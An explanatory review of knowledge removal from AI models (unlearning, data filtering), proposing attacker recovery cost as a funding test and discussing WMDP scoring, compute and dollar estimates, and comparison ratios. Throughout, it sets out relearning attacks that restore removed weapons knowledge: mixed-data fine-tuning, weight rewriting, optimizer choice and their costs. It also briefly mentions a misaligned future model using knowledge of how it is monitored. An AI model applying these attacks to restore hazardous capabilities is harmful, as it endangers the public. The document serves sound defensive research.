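# Attacker recovery cost as the test for funding knowledge removal from AI models

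## Why knowledge removal needs a funding test

Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave an AI model without certain knowledge. In AI safety, that knowledge is mostly technical and mostly about weapons, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, produce a toxic chemical, or break into a computer network. A developer can keep such material out of the training data, or try to remove it from a model that has already learned it. Either way, someone with a copy of the model can train the knowledge back in, and researchers have done this often enough that many of them now doubt the whole approach. Their doubt may well be right, but it usually rests much more on the fact that the attacks work than on what they cost.

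### Pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterward.

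When a company keeps a model's weights private, people use the model through the company's servers, where it can screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. With open weights, anyone can download the model, and the developer gives up nearly all of this control. Users can switch off any filter that came with the model and fine-tune the model for any purpose. The developer also can't take the model back. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, but had no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

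*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Developers of those closed models have recently rated them high-risk for biological and cyber misuse and put safeguards around them. If the lag holds, open models of similar ability will circulate within about a year, and nobody will be able to enforce the same safeguards on them, so any protection would have to be built into the weights.

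### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

The most common safeguard inside a model's weights is refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal) can extract it. Entrants in one 2025 competition found over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

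Unlearning is more ambitious. The developer names a forget domain, the knowledge to remove, and a retain domain, the knowledge to keep, and then trains the model further with both in view. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method of this kind under the name RMU. It minimises a loss, the number that training drives down, with two parts:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

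The forget loss pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text away from their usual values. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model, and the constant α sets how heavily the retain loss counts.

Data filtering acts earlier, removing material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1% of the compute of the training run it served, though it also removed many harmless documents. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on controlling what models can do, note that filtering works only if the developer finds almost every document that contributes to the capability. The developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to train the model again.

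None of this stops someone who has the weights from fine-tuning the model on forget-domain text. Further training to restore removed knowledge is called a relearning attack, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes it as the most practically relevant threat for open-weight models. The attacker may not need hazardous text. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which training on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data restored supposedly unlearned knowledge.

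### Suppression and removal

Harmless text cannot teach a model about weapons, so if a model regains weapons knowledge after training on harmless text, that knowledge must have been in the weights all along. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) separates two goals of "unlearning". Removal ends the influence of certain information on the weights. Suppression keeps the information out of the model's outputs but may leave it in the weights. According to the paper, most unlearning methods for generative models suppress information.

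Work from 2026 mostly supports them. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut a small model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%. The same model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, and the paper concludes that the method steers the model toward refusing and does not erase the facts. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware. Compression adds no information, so any knowledge that reappears must still have been in the model. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes relearning to "spurious suppressors" that models pick up during unlearning and that cover the target knowledge.

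The surest way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it, which researchers often call the gold standard. A model trained the same way but without a whole forget domain is a never-trained model. Cooper and colleagues keep "gold standard" in quotation marks because even this model may produce what its makers left out. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, which can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because of people's personal photographs. So leaving out the data doesn't guarantee that a model lacks the capability, and the capability is what matters for weapons knowledge.

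### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Researchers need to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. Most work on unlearning for safety uses WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so blind guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

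The questions are a deliberate proxy. They cover knowledge that leads to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Research on enhancing known pathogens, for instance, is a precursor to developing new ones. To test this proxy, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the private ones under that unlearning method, though it comes from two models and one domain.

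A model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A low score may reflect suppression rather than removal, in which case a relearning attack will quickly raise the score. Cooper and colleagues also criticize the multiple-choice format because it gives little sign of how a model would help someone who already has half the answer.

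### Why safety is harder than privacy

Unlearning began as a way to delete personal data, not as a safety method. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked whether a company could honour such a request without retraining its model from scratch. In this setting, the target is a list of records, and the standard for success is fairly clear. The model should resemble one never trained on those records.

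When developers remove knowledge for safety, they are targeting a capability, which no list of records defines. They make the model unlearn some samples of hazardous text and hope the effect carries over to everything similar. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that this makes success hard to define, let alone evaluate. It is much less clear what a model should output after losing an answer than what it means to teach it one.

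Deleting every known hazardous document may not remove the capability, since a model can rebuild it from what remains. But the privacy standard is stricter than safety requires. Traces of a person's medical record in the weights may be a legal problem even if they are useless to everyone, while a weapons protocol matters only if somebody can turn what is left of it into working help at a price they would pay.

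### The case against unlearning as a safety method

Barez and colleagues give the fullest statement of the pessimistic view. They regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning and argue that its limits are "particularly severe" when the aim is to control capabilities. One reason is that models can relearn what was removed. Another is that the same facts serve good and bad ends, and dangerous capabilities can emerge from combinations of harmless ones. A model that writes secure code, for example, has to understand vulnerabilities. Cooper and colleagues make the same point with school chemistry, from which a capable reader can derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A user can also put the missing information into the prompt and let the model reason from there. Cooper and colleagues advise policymakers to stop expecting models that can do "everything but X", and they doubt that the technical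 methods will improve much soon.

The dual-use argument has a sharper, logical form. Suppose that facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants to remove C. If the developer removes only C, a model that reasons well will work it out again from A and B. The developer could remove A or B too, but that takes more from the retain domain than intended. Crippling the model's reasoning would also work, but it would make the model useless. The remaining option is to train in an exception for this one inference, which would be so unlike everything else the model does that it would probably be shallow and easy to undo. This problem matters more as models get better at combining facts.

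The argument is strong where the dangerous conclusion follows from things many people need to know, as in much of cybersecurity, and weaker for experimental results that nobody could derive by reasoning alone. Early evidence shows real but limited collateral damage. Li and colleagues' method removed much of the models' knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, but left college-level biology and computer science largely intact. They did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss. Casper and colleagues found that filtering seems to build durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science, but not when it covers a niche topic. If that pattern holds, the most durable removals will tend to be those that harm legitimate users most.

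Measuring the cost of an attack cannot answer this objection. A removal could be extremely expensive to reverse and still leave a model that virologists cannot use, so a funder has to assess the retain domain separately. The objection from relearning, by contrast, depends entirely on the cost of the attack.

### The case for it

Removal is attractive mainly because it does not depend on foreseeing the attacker's prompts. A developer who trains a model to refuse has to worry about jailbreaks that have not been invented yet. If the knowledge is missing, Li and colleagues argue, a successful jailbreak gains the attacker little. They were thinking mainly of closed models, where the company would serve the unlearned version to the public and keep the full one for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. In a small test on one model, an automated search for jailbreaks extracted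 an answer in fewer than 50 steps before unlearning, but failed after 2,500 steps once the model had been unlearned. This is little evidence about open weights, since the search changed only the prompt.

Another hope is that removing knowledge would reduce the danger from the AI system itself, rather than from its users. A future model that pursued goals its developers did not intend would be less dangerous without detailed knowledge of how they monitor it or how to attack computer systems. Even Barez and colleagues accept that unlearning could help by removing a model's knowledge of its own situation. This works only for information that the model cannot easily rediscover, and it would offer little protection against a system far more capable than people. For future models below that level, the lack of facts truly absent from the weights would be a real constraint, and developers could test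 for it more easily than they can test a model's intentions.

Removing knowledge after training has a poor record so far, but filtering the pretraining data looks more effective. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data resisted tampering more than ten times as well as the best post-training defences it tested, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. It is not obvious whether that is enough, because 300 million tokens is a lot of text for an amateur to assemble but very little compared with the trillions in a pretraining run.

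The same difficulty affects every result in the field. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defence can at most make this "sufficiently onerous". A funder therefore learns almost nothing new from a report that an attack succeeded. An attacker might undo one defence in minutes on one rented processor, but need nearly as many resources to undo another as to train a new model. Both defences are "broken", but only the first is worthless. They differ in recovery cost, which is the least compute, data and labour that an attacker needs to bring the removed capability back to a stated level. A funding test has to specify how high that cost must be, and compared with what, before more research on removal deserves money.

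## How the cost of recovering removed knowledge is measured

A model has no single recovery cost. The figure depends on which capability the attacker wants back, how a tester measures it, and what score counts as success. Once the tester has fixed those, the earlier definition can be written as

recovery cost = the lowest (compute + data + labour) of any attack that reaches the score

Adding the three terms requires a common unit, which in practice is money. Papers on relearning usually report training steps, examples or tokens instead, and seldom estimate what the attack would have cost.

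### The cheapest attack

The definition takes the lowest cost because the attacker chooses the method. Testers try only a few attacks, and which ones they choose can reverse the verdict. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made small language models unlearn facts about fictional authors, then fine-tuned them on retain-domain text, forget-domain text, or a mixture. They scored how much of the forgotten text a model could reproduce on a scale from 0 to 1. One 3-billion-parameter model, unlearned with the RMU method described above, scored 0.054 before any attack. Retain text raised the score to 0.123 and forget text to 0.139, but the mixture raised it to 0.755. A tester who skipped the mixture would have reported that the removal was fairly robust.

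In the same experiments, neither text consistently worked better alone. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget text badly, the harmless retain text recovered more than the forget text did (0.331 against 0.222). Recovery also depends on the type of attack. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that attacks which change the weights often restored unlearned models to near their original accuracy. Automated prompt searches should be less effective, according to the paper, because unlearning garbles the signal that guides the search.

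Averaging over attacks overstates how hard the knowledge is to recover, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. *Deep Ignorance*, the data-filtering study, ran four fine-tuning attacks on each model, two that updated all the weights and two that trained a small add-on, and plotted the mean.

A badly damaged model can also look resistant because it reveals little after an attack. After gradient ascent, one of Chen and colleagues' smaller models scored 0.199 for general usefulness, compared with 0.596 for a model that had never seen the forgotten facts. They conclude that a model this damaged is not meaningfully robust.

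### Steps, examples and tokens

A training step covers one batch of examples, and a step count leaves out how many examples the batch held and how long they were. *Deep Ignorance* lists the largest attacks in earlier papers that tried to draw dual-use biology out of models with at least a billion parameters. Three of them, by Łucki and colleagues (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) and Qi and colleagues (2024), show the problem:

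| Attack | Unique examples | Examples per step | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The last column multiplies steps by batch size. The result is an upper bound, because the list gives each paper's maximum for each quantity and those maxima may come from different runs. Even so, Łucki and colleagues' attack looks six times as large as Tamirisa and colleagues' by steps but about one-twentieth as large by examples processed. The *Deep Ignorance* attack was ten times as large as Qi and colleagues' in steps, but only 2.5 times as large in examples processed and 1.6 times as large in unique examples. These figures also cover whole runs, some of which continued well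 after the attack had succeeded.

Examples also vary in length. A short question with its answer may take fifty tokens, while *Deep Ignorance* trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Counting tokens instead of examples accounts for this difference, but each token takes more compute to process in a larger model, so token counts are comparable only between models of similar size.

The number of unique examples measures how much material the attacker had to find. Reusing text takes more compute but no further searching. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* came from two passes over 24,453 scientific papers, so the attacker needed only about 150 million tokens of distinct text.

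### From tokens to compute and money

A standard rule, which *Deep Ignorance* takes from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, converts tokens into arithmetic operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters and went through 550 billion tokens of pretraining, so the rule gives

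attack: 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

pretraining: 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

The attack therefore used about 0.06% as much compute as pretraining. Both runs trained the same model, so the factor of 6 and the parameter count cancel, leaving 305 million attack tokens divided by 550 billion pretraining tokens.

The rule is approximate. In pretraining, the team measured about 8.3 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, mainly because their software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. An attack that trains only a small add-on needs fewer than 6, since most of the weights stay fixed. Errors of this size matter little when attacks differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

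GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run, are easier to price but depend on how well the attacker uses the hardware. The *Deep Ignorance* attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours. Pretraining took about 15,600 GPU-hours on the similar H100. The attack therefore took 0.2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, nearly four times its share of operations, because its processors ran much less efficiently. At the team's pretraining speed, the same attack would have taken under 10 GPU-hours.

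An H200 rented for $6.88 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the 34 hours would cost about $234. Amazon Web Services charged $5.97 to $6.87 an hour in most regions before a price update due in October, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. At those rates, the attack would cost $203 to $233.

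Such prices go out of date quickly. The rate in EconoTimes had risen 14.7% in a week. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that in January 2026 Amazon raised the hourly price of a machine with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 in most regions. The price later reached $47.76. The same attack would have cost $147 before the January rise, $169 after it and $203 at the later price, although the defence had not changed. On H100s, at the $2.95 an hour in EconoTimes, it would cost about $100 if the smaller memory sufficed and the attack ran equally fast. Operation counts are therefore better for comparing defences over time, but a dated price is better for judging who could afford an attack.

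### Fixed score or fixed cost

A tester can set a target score and measure the resources needed to reach it, or set a budget and measure how far the score rises. Setting a budget is much easier, which suits papers that compare many unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for example, gives every unlearned model the same attack (five passes over 50 forget-domain documents, capped at 500 steps) and reports how much accuracy returns. The paper deliberately limits the attack so that the result reflects how readily the knowledge comes back. It claims only to rank the models, and notes that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them.

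A ranking like this helps researchers choose between methods, but funders cannot use it to work out the recovery cost. Suppose one model regains 15 percentage points and another regains 5 under the same budget. The second model might need twice that budget to regain 15 points, or a thousand times as much. With a larger budget, the ranking might even reverse.

The size of the accuracy gain can also mislead. Suppose unlearning leaves model A at 25% accuracy and model B at 35%, and an attack then raises A to 40% and B to 42%. A has gained more than twice as much, but B is slightly more useful to the attacker. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* therefore measures recovered knowledge by accuracy after the attack, on questions held out of the attack's training data, and compares methods at points where their starting accuracies match. Holding questions out also matters for recovery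 cost, because an attacker who had to supply every answer during training would gain nothing by getting those answers back.

Measuring how much training an attacker needs to reach a fixed score takes a longer run, because the tester has to keep training the model, test it at intervals and record when its score crosses the target. To do this properly, the tester also has to tune the attack for each model, since an attack that suits one defence may be inefficient against another.

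### Relearning convergence delay

Both approaches look at one point in the attack. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, proposed a measure that covers all of it. At every step they take the model's error on the forgotten data and subtract the error of a model fully trained on that data, then add up the differences:

relearning convergence delay = sum over steps 0 to K of (error after the step − error of a fully trained model)

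The difficulty of recovering removed knowledge can be measured as the area between the relearning curve and the lowest error it can reach, on a graph of error against steps. Suppose an attacker tests two models at five equally spaced points, and adding up the error gaps at those points approximates the area. Model A's gaps are 40, 10, 5, 2 and 0 points, which add up to 57. Model B's are 40, 38, 35, 20 and 0, which add up to 133. Both models recover fully at the same point, but A had closed three-quarters of its gap a quarter of the way through the attack, when B had barely improved. Measuring only the time to full recovery would miss this difference.

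The full definition lets the attack run forever. Tran and Woo show that, for plain gradient descent (the simplest training algorithm) on an idealised, bowl-shaped loss, stopping after K steps loses little because the missing part shrinks exponentially as K grows. They also show that the delay is at most the starting error gap multiplied by a number that describes how unevenly the loss curves in different directions; uneven curvature slows gradient descent.

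A related weakness of the measure is that a model can get a long delay simply by starting with a very large error, as a badly damaged model would. In Tran and Woo's tests on image classifiers, one existing method, SALUN, had a long delay but poor accuracy on the images it was supposed to keep. In one test, it classified 57% of those images correctly, compared with 93% for a classifier retrained without the forgotten images.

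The result also depends on the training algorithm. On classifiers attacked with gradient descent, smaller steps raised the delay slightly and mostly preserved the ranking of methods. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, cannot be trained with gradient descent alone, so Tran and Woo restored its removed ability to generate nudity with Adam, a common algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. The additions they had designed to lengthen the delay shortened it in this test, from 538 to 517 for one base method and from 530 to 507 for another. They attribute the reversal to Adam, though the kind of model had also changed. If they are right, an attacker could undo part of the defence by choosing a different training algorithm.

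Tran and Woo tested only image models, so it is unclear how their measure behaves on language models. The measure seems useful for comparing removal methods under one standard attack. It is awkward as a recovery cost because its unit is error multiplied by steps, and because it gives weight to every part of the curve when an attacker mostly cares about when the model becomes useful.

### Attacks that fail to finish

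Sometimes the budget runs out before the score reaches the target. The tester then knows only that this attack needs more computation than the budget allowed. If recovery had not come after 305 million tokens, the tester could not have known whether it would come at 310 million or at 30 billion. Statisticians call this a censored observation, and it should be reported as "more than 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations", with no claim about how much more.

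Even this lower bound covers only the attack that the tester ran, and a different attack might have a lower cost. *Deep Ignorance* states that other attacks would probably extract more knowledge from its models. A successful attack gives a firm upper bound, because the true recovery cost cannot exceed the cost of an attack that reached the target. Better attacks can only lower that bound. The reliability of a lower bound depends on how much effort went into the failed attack, so a funder should give more weight to a failure when the tester had a good reason to want the attack to succeed, such as an outside team offered a prize for breaking the defence.

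Calculating a lower bound also requires published details of the attack. According to *Deep Ignorance*, OpenAI ran extensive fine-tuning attacks on its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 but did not report the examples, batch sizes or steps, so nobody outside the company can convert that work into a recovery cost.

### What counts as recovered

All of these measures depend on the score, and the usual score is easy to inflate. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 53%, seven points better than this rule, which requires no knowledge of biology. One filtered version scored 40%. An attack could raise that to 46% by teaching the model only to choose the longest answer.

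The answer options also contain clues other than length. *Deep Ignorance* gave three larger models the options without the questions, and they picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. Removing those left a harder test of 868 questions, on which the unfiltered model's score fell to 43%.

Fill-in scoring, which researchers call cloze scoring, goes further by never showing the model the options together. The tester gives the model only the question and calculates the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, corrected for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This prevents the model from choosing an answer by comparing the options, for example because one is suspiciously detailed. The team had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of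 the above" among the answers, which left 1,076. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular open-weight model from Meta, scored 72% on the ordinary test and 46% with fill-in scoring.

Multiple-choice and fill-in scores can lead to opposite conclusions about an attack. When the team attacked filtered models by altering their internal activations, the multiple-choice score rose surprisingly far but the fill-in score did not. The team suspects the attack gave the models a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, the team trained filtered models on biology texts deliberately filled with errors, and the models' scores on the weapons-related questions often rose. False texts should not teach true facts, so at least part of that rise probably comes from the test rather than from recovered knowledge.

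Fill-in scoring leaves little room to measure partial recovery. The unfiltered model scored 36% and chance is 25%, so only 11 percentage points separate no recovery from full recovery. With 1,076 questions, sampling error alone is about three points in either direction. A tester can tell full recovery from none, but can hardly tell when recovery is half complete. Larger and better-trained models would give a wider range.

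The measured cost depends just as much on the target the attacker has to reach. A natural target is the score of the same model without any removal, since the defence took that performance away. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, this would mean restoring a model that gets nearly two in three fill-in questions wrong. The cost of doing so is some evidence about the defence, but much weaker evidence of what it would cost to get a model that could help someone build a weapon.

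### Data, expertise and checking

Compute was probably the cheapest part of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which argues that good training data may be the real bottleneck. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions. From this, *Deep Ignorance* infers that a fine-tuning set of similar quality might take a good deal of expert time and cost tens of thousands of dollars, roughly a hundred or more times the cost of renting the compute. This estimate could be too high, because the $200,000 also paid for writing and checking the test questions, or too low, because collecting truly dangerous material instead of a proxy may take expertise that is much harder to find.

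The amount of data an attacker needs also depends on the defence. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that a small number of relevant examples fully restored the knowledge in its unlearned models, and that training on text from either the biology or the cyber part of WMDP restored knowledge of the other part. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and the success of the attack is not yet well understood, so a cost estimate that assumes 24,453 papers could be far too high.

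Unlike compute, expertise is mostly an upfront cost for the attacker. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the code, hardware and skill to run thousands, and the extra steps cost very little. A defence that raises the requirement from 100 steps to 5,000 therefore adds almost nothing to the labour cost. A defence that forced the attacker to gather new data or invent a new method would add much more.

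The attacker also has to find out whether the recovered knowledge is correct. Researchers can test the model against an answer key and stop when the score is high enough. An attacker who needs the model's help has no answer key for the questions that matter, and a partly recovered model will give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Checking the answers may take an expert, a library or laboratory work, and a mistake in a long protocol can waste weeks. The compute figures above don't include this checking. It could be the largest cost for a novice and close to nothing for a trained virologist, so the recovery cost of the same defence can vary greatly between attackers.

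## What the recovery cost should be compared with

Researchers often say that removal should force an attacker to start from scratch. That could mean training a new model from random weights, or teaching the material to a capable model that has never seen it. Teaching is far cheaper, because a capable model has already been trained on scientific English and ordinary chemistry and biology. The same recovery cost can therefore look nearly ideal compared with teaching and negligible compared with training a new model. A funder also has to consider what the attacker would do if the model did not exist, since that may be cheaper still.

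### Two meanings of "from scratch"

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) set the more ambitious goal of making harmful fine-tuning so difficult that an attacker "would rather start from scratch" than use the released model. The ideal model would give an attacker no advantage over random weights on harmful tasks, while still speeding up fine-tuning for harmless ones. A developer could pursue this by increasing the data or compute the attacker needs. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) lists such methods among the possible protections for models that anyone can download.

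Work on unlearning mostly uses a model that was never trained on the removed material as its baseline. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) calls this model the oracle. An attacker who starts from the oracle has to teach it only the missing material.

Each meaning gives a ratio:

scratch ratio = recovery cost ÷ cost of training a new model from random weights to the same capability

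never-trained ratio = recovery cost ÷ cost of teaching the same capability to a never-trained model

Suppose that training a new model takes 10²² operations and that teaching the material to a never-trained model takes 10¹⁹. A developer removes the knowledge from an existing model, and the best attack brings it back for 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Counting only compute,

never-trained ratio = (5 × 10¹⁸) ÷ 10¹⁹ = 0.5

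scratch ratio = (5 × 10¹⁸) ÷ 10²² = 0.0005

This result would satisfy a funder who required recovery to cost at least half as much as teaching the knowledge to a model never trained on it, but not one who required recovery to cost at least 1% as much as training a new model. The recovery cost is only a twentieth of that second threshold.

A better removal method would not change the second funder's mind. If the method left no trace of the material, recovery would cost 10¹⁹ operations and the scratch ratio would still be only 0.001. The two ratios are linked:

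scratch ratio = never-trained ratio × (cost of teaching a never-trained model ÷ cost of training a new model)

Removal can raise the never-trained ratio. The fraction in brackets depends on how much a model's general knowledge, which the developer wants to keep, helps it learn the forget domain.

### For and against the scratch test

The scratch ratio is appealing because a value of 1 clearly means that the attacker gains nothing from having the weights, so releasing them has done no harm in the forget domain. The denominator is also fairly easy to estimate for a published model from its size and the number of tokens it was trained on, whereas a never-trained counterpart may not exist.

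High scratch ratios are possible in other settings. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for many parties to train and run a model together without any of them getting a usable copy. One of its tests fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model pieced together from parts that no longer fitted each other. Repairing the model took roughly 60% of the compute of training from scratch, a scratch ratio of about 0.6. But before the repair, it predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. The mismatch had destroyed its English along with everything else, whereas a developer who removes weapons knowledge wants to release a model that still works.

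For a working model, the scratch ratio is likely to be tiny. The whole attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.06% as much compute as pretraining. Had it failed completely, it would have shown only that the scratch ratio for that attack was above 0.0006. The ratio also seems to fall as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as unfiltered models of the same size. This fine-tuning took a smaller share of pretraining compute for larger models. If that trend continues, using the same filter on a much larger model could raise the attacker's cost in dollars while lowering the scratch ratio.

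It is also unclear whether a funder should want a scratch ratio near 1. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who can spend perhaps a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. If the model cost $100 million to train, a ratio of 0.1 would put recovery at $10 million, beyond this attacker's budget, so the defence would not need a ratio of 1. If the model cost $1 million, a ratio of 0.1 would be too low, because the attacker could easily pay the $100,000 needed for recovery.

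An attacker may want the released model's capability only in the forget domain. A smaller model trained mostly on science might match the released model there at a fraction of its training cost, and the recovery cost should then be divided by that smaller cost instead of the published pretraining compute. Nobody seems to have measured this for hazardous knowledge, but ratios that use the released model's full training cost probably understate how well a defence performs by this test.

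None of this limits methods that make the weights hard to train rather than remove knowledge from them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that one such method, SpecDef, resisted training about as well on a model that had not been through unlearning first. In principle, these methods could raise the recovery cost above the cost of teaching a never-trained model. But they are a separate line of research, and a funder should not count their results in favour of removal.

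### For and against the never-trained test

The never-trained ratio isolates the effect of the removal. Both models in the comparison have the same general knowledge, so its effect cancels out, and a ratio well below 1 means that the attacker benefited from something left in the weights. The never-trained ratio is therefore the better measure of scientific progress. A researcher who raises it from 0.01 to 0.5 has learned a great deal about how to remove knowledge from a network, even if the scratch ratio stays below 0.001.

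A model with a perfect never-trained ratio of 1 may still offer no protection. If a never-trained model can learn the material in an afternoon on one rented processor, an attacker can restore it to the model that scored 1 just as quickly. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) construct a toy model that holds no information about the removed material, by a standard mathematical measure. They prove that it learns the material in a single training step, because the features it kept already supported the task. Real forget domains are much larger, but the proof shows that removing the information does not, in general, guarantee slow relearning.

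The test is also expensive to run, because someone has to train a comparison model from scratch without the knowledge to be removed. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, omits this comparison for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because training from scratch would have cost too much. The cost would be far higher for a frontier language model. Researchers therefore use small models or test the removal of harmless knowledge, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, and a funder has to guess how well the results carry over.

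In theory, removal alone should raise the recovery cost to at most about the cost of teaching a never-trained model, because a method can't remove more knowledge than the model has. But measured ratios of recovery cost to teaching cost sometimes exceed 1. *UNO* ran the same short attack, with 20 examples and 50 updates, on unlearned and never-trained image generators, then counted how often each produced the forgotten kind of image. Every unlearned model produced it less often than the never-trained one for handwritten digits, but more often for photographs of celebrities. Each figure came from a single run, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little, but their direction was consistent within each dataset.

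Rosati and colleagues found a ratio well above 1 in a very small language model. They counted the training steps each version needed to perform a target task:

| Starting point | Steps to recover the task |
|---|---|
| Model never trained on the task | about 75 |
| Model after removal | about 252 |
| Random weights | more than 1,000 |

Taken at face value, the never-trained ratio is 3.4 and the scratch ratio is below 0.25. The scratch ratio's denominator covers only training random weights on the target task, and it would be larger if it included pretraining a new model first. The removal apparently made the weights harder to train, as well as taking out the knowledge.

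An attacker could remove that awkwardness with little effort. In one paired run, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights in an equivalent form, without changing the model's outputs, and the number of steps fell from 280 to 25. The ratio of 25 to 75, or 0.33, would also be misleading, because the never-trained model's 75 steps came from the ordinary attack, and that model might have learned faster if its weights had been rewritten too. A fair ratio would use the attack that needs the fewest steps for each model.

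The same problem affects much larger models. When Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, its accuracy on held-out questions after a fixed amount of training rose from 45.3% to 54.0%. The unmodified unfiltered model reached 60.0%. They also slowed the unfiltered model so that it needed 225 updates to reach a target accuracy on its training questions, compared with 150 for the unmodified filtered model, even though nothing had been removed from the unfiltered one. They argue that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once an attacker can rewrite the weights this way. That goes somewhat further than their results, since the filtered model still trailed by six points on held-out questions and they had only three runs of each. But the results do mean that a funder should treat any ratio above 1 as a sign of a weak attack or a damaged model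 until someone has ruled out both.

### The normalised robustness score

Lee and colleagues measure progress toward the never-trained model differently. They run the same relearning attacks on three models: one treated with the new method, one treated with ordinary unlearning, and one trained on filtered data. They then calculate

robustness = (P_method − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

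where P is a model's performance in the forget domain after the attack. The score is 0 if the new method does no better than ordinary unlearning and 1 if it does as well as filtering. To find P, they try several learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and keep the one that recovers the most.

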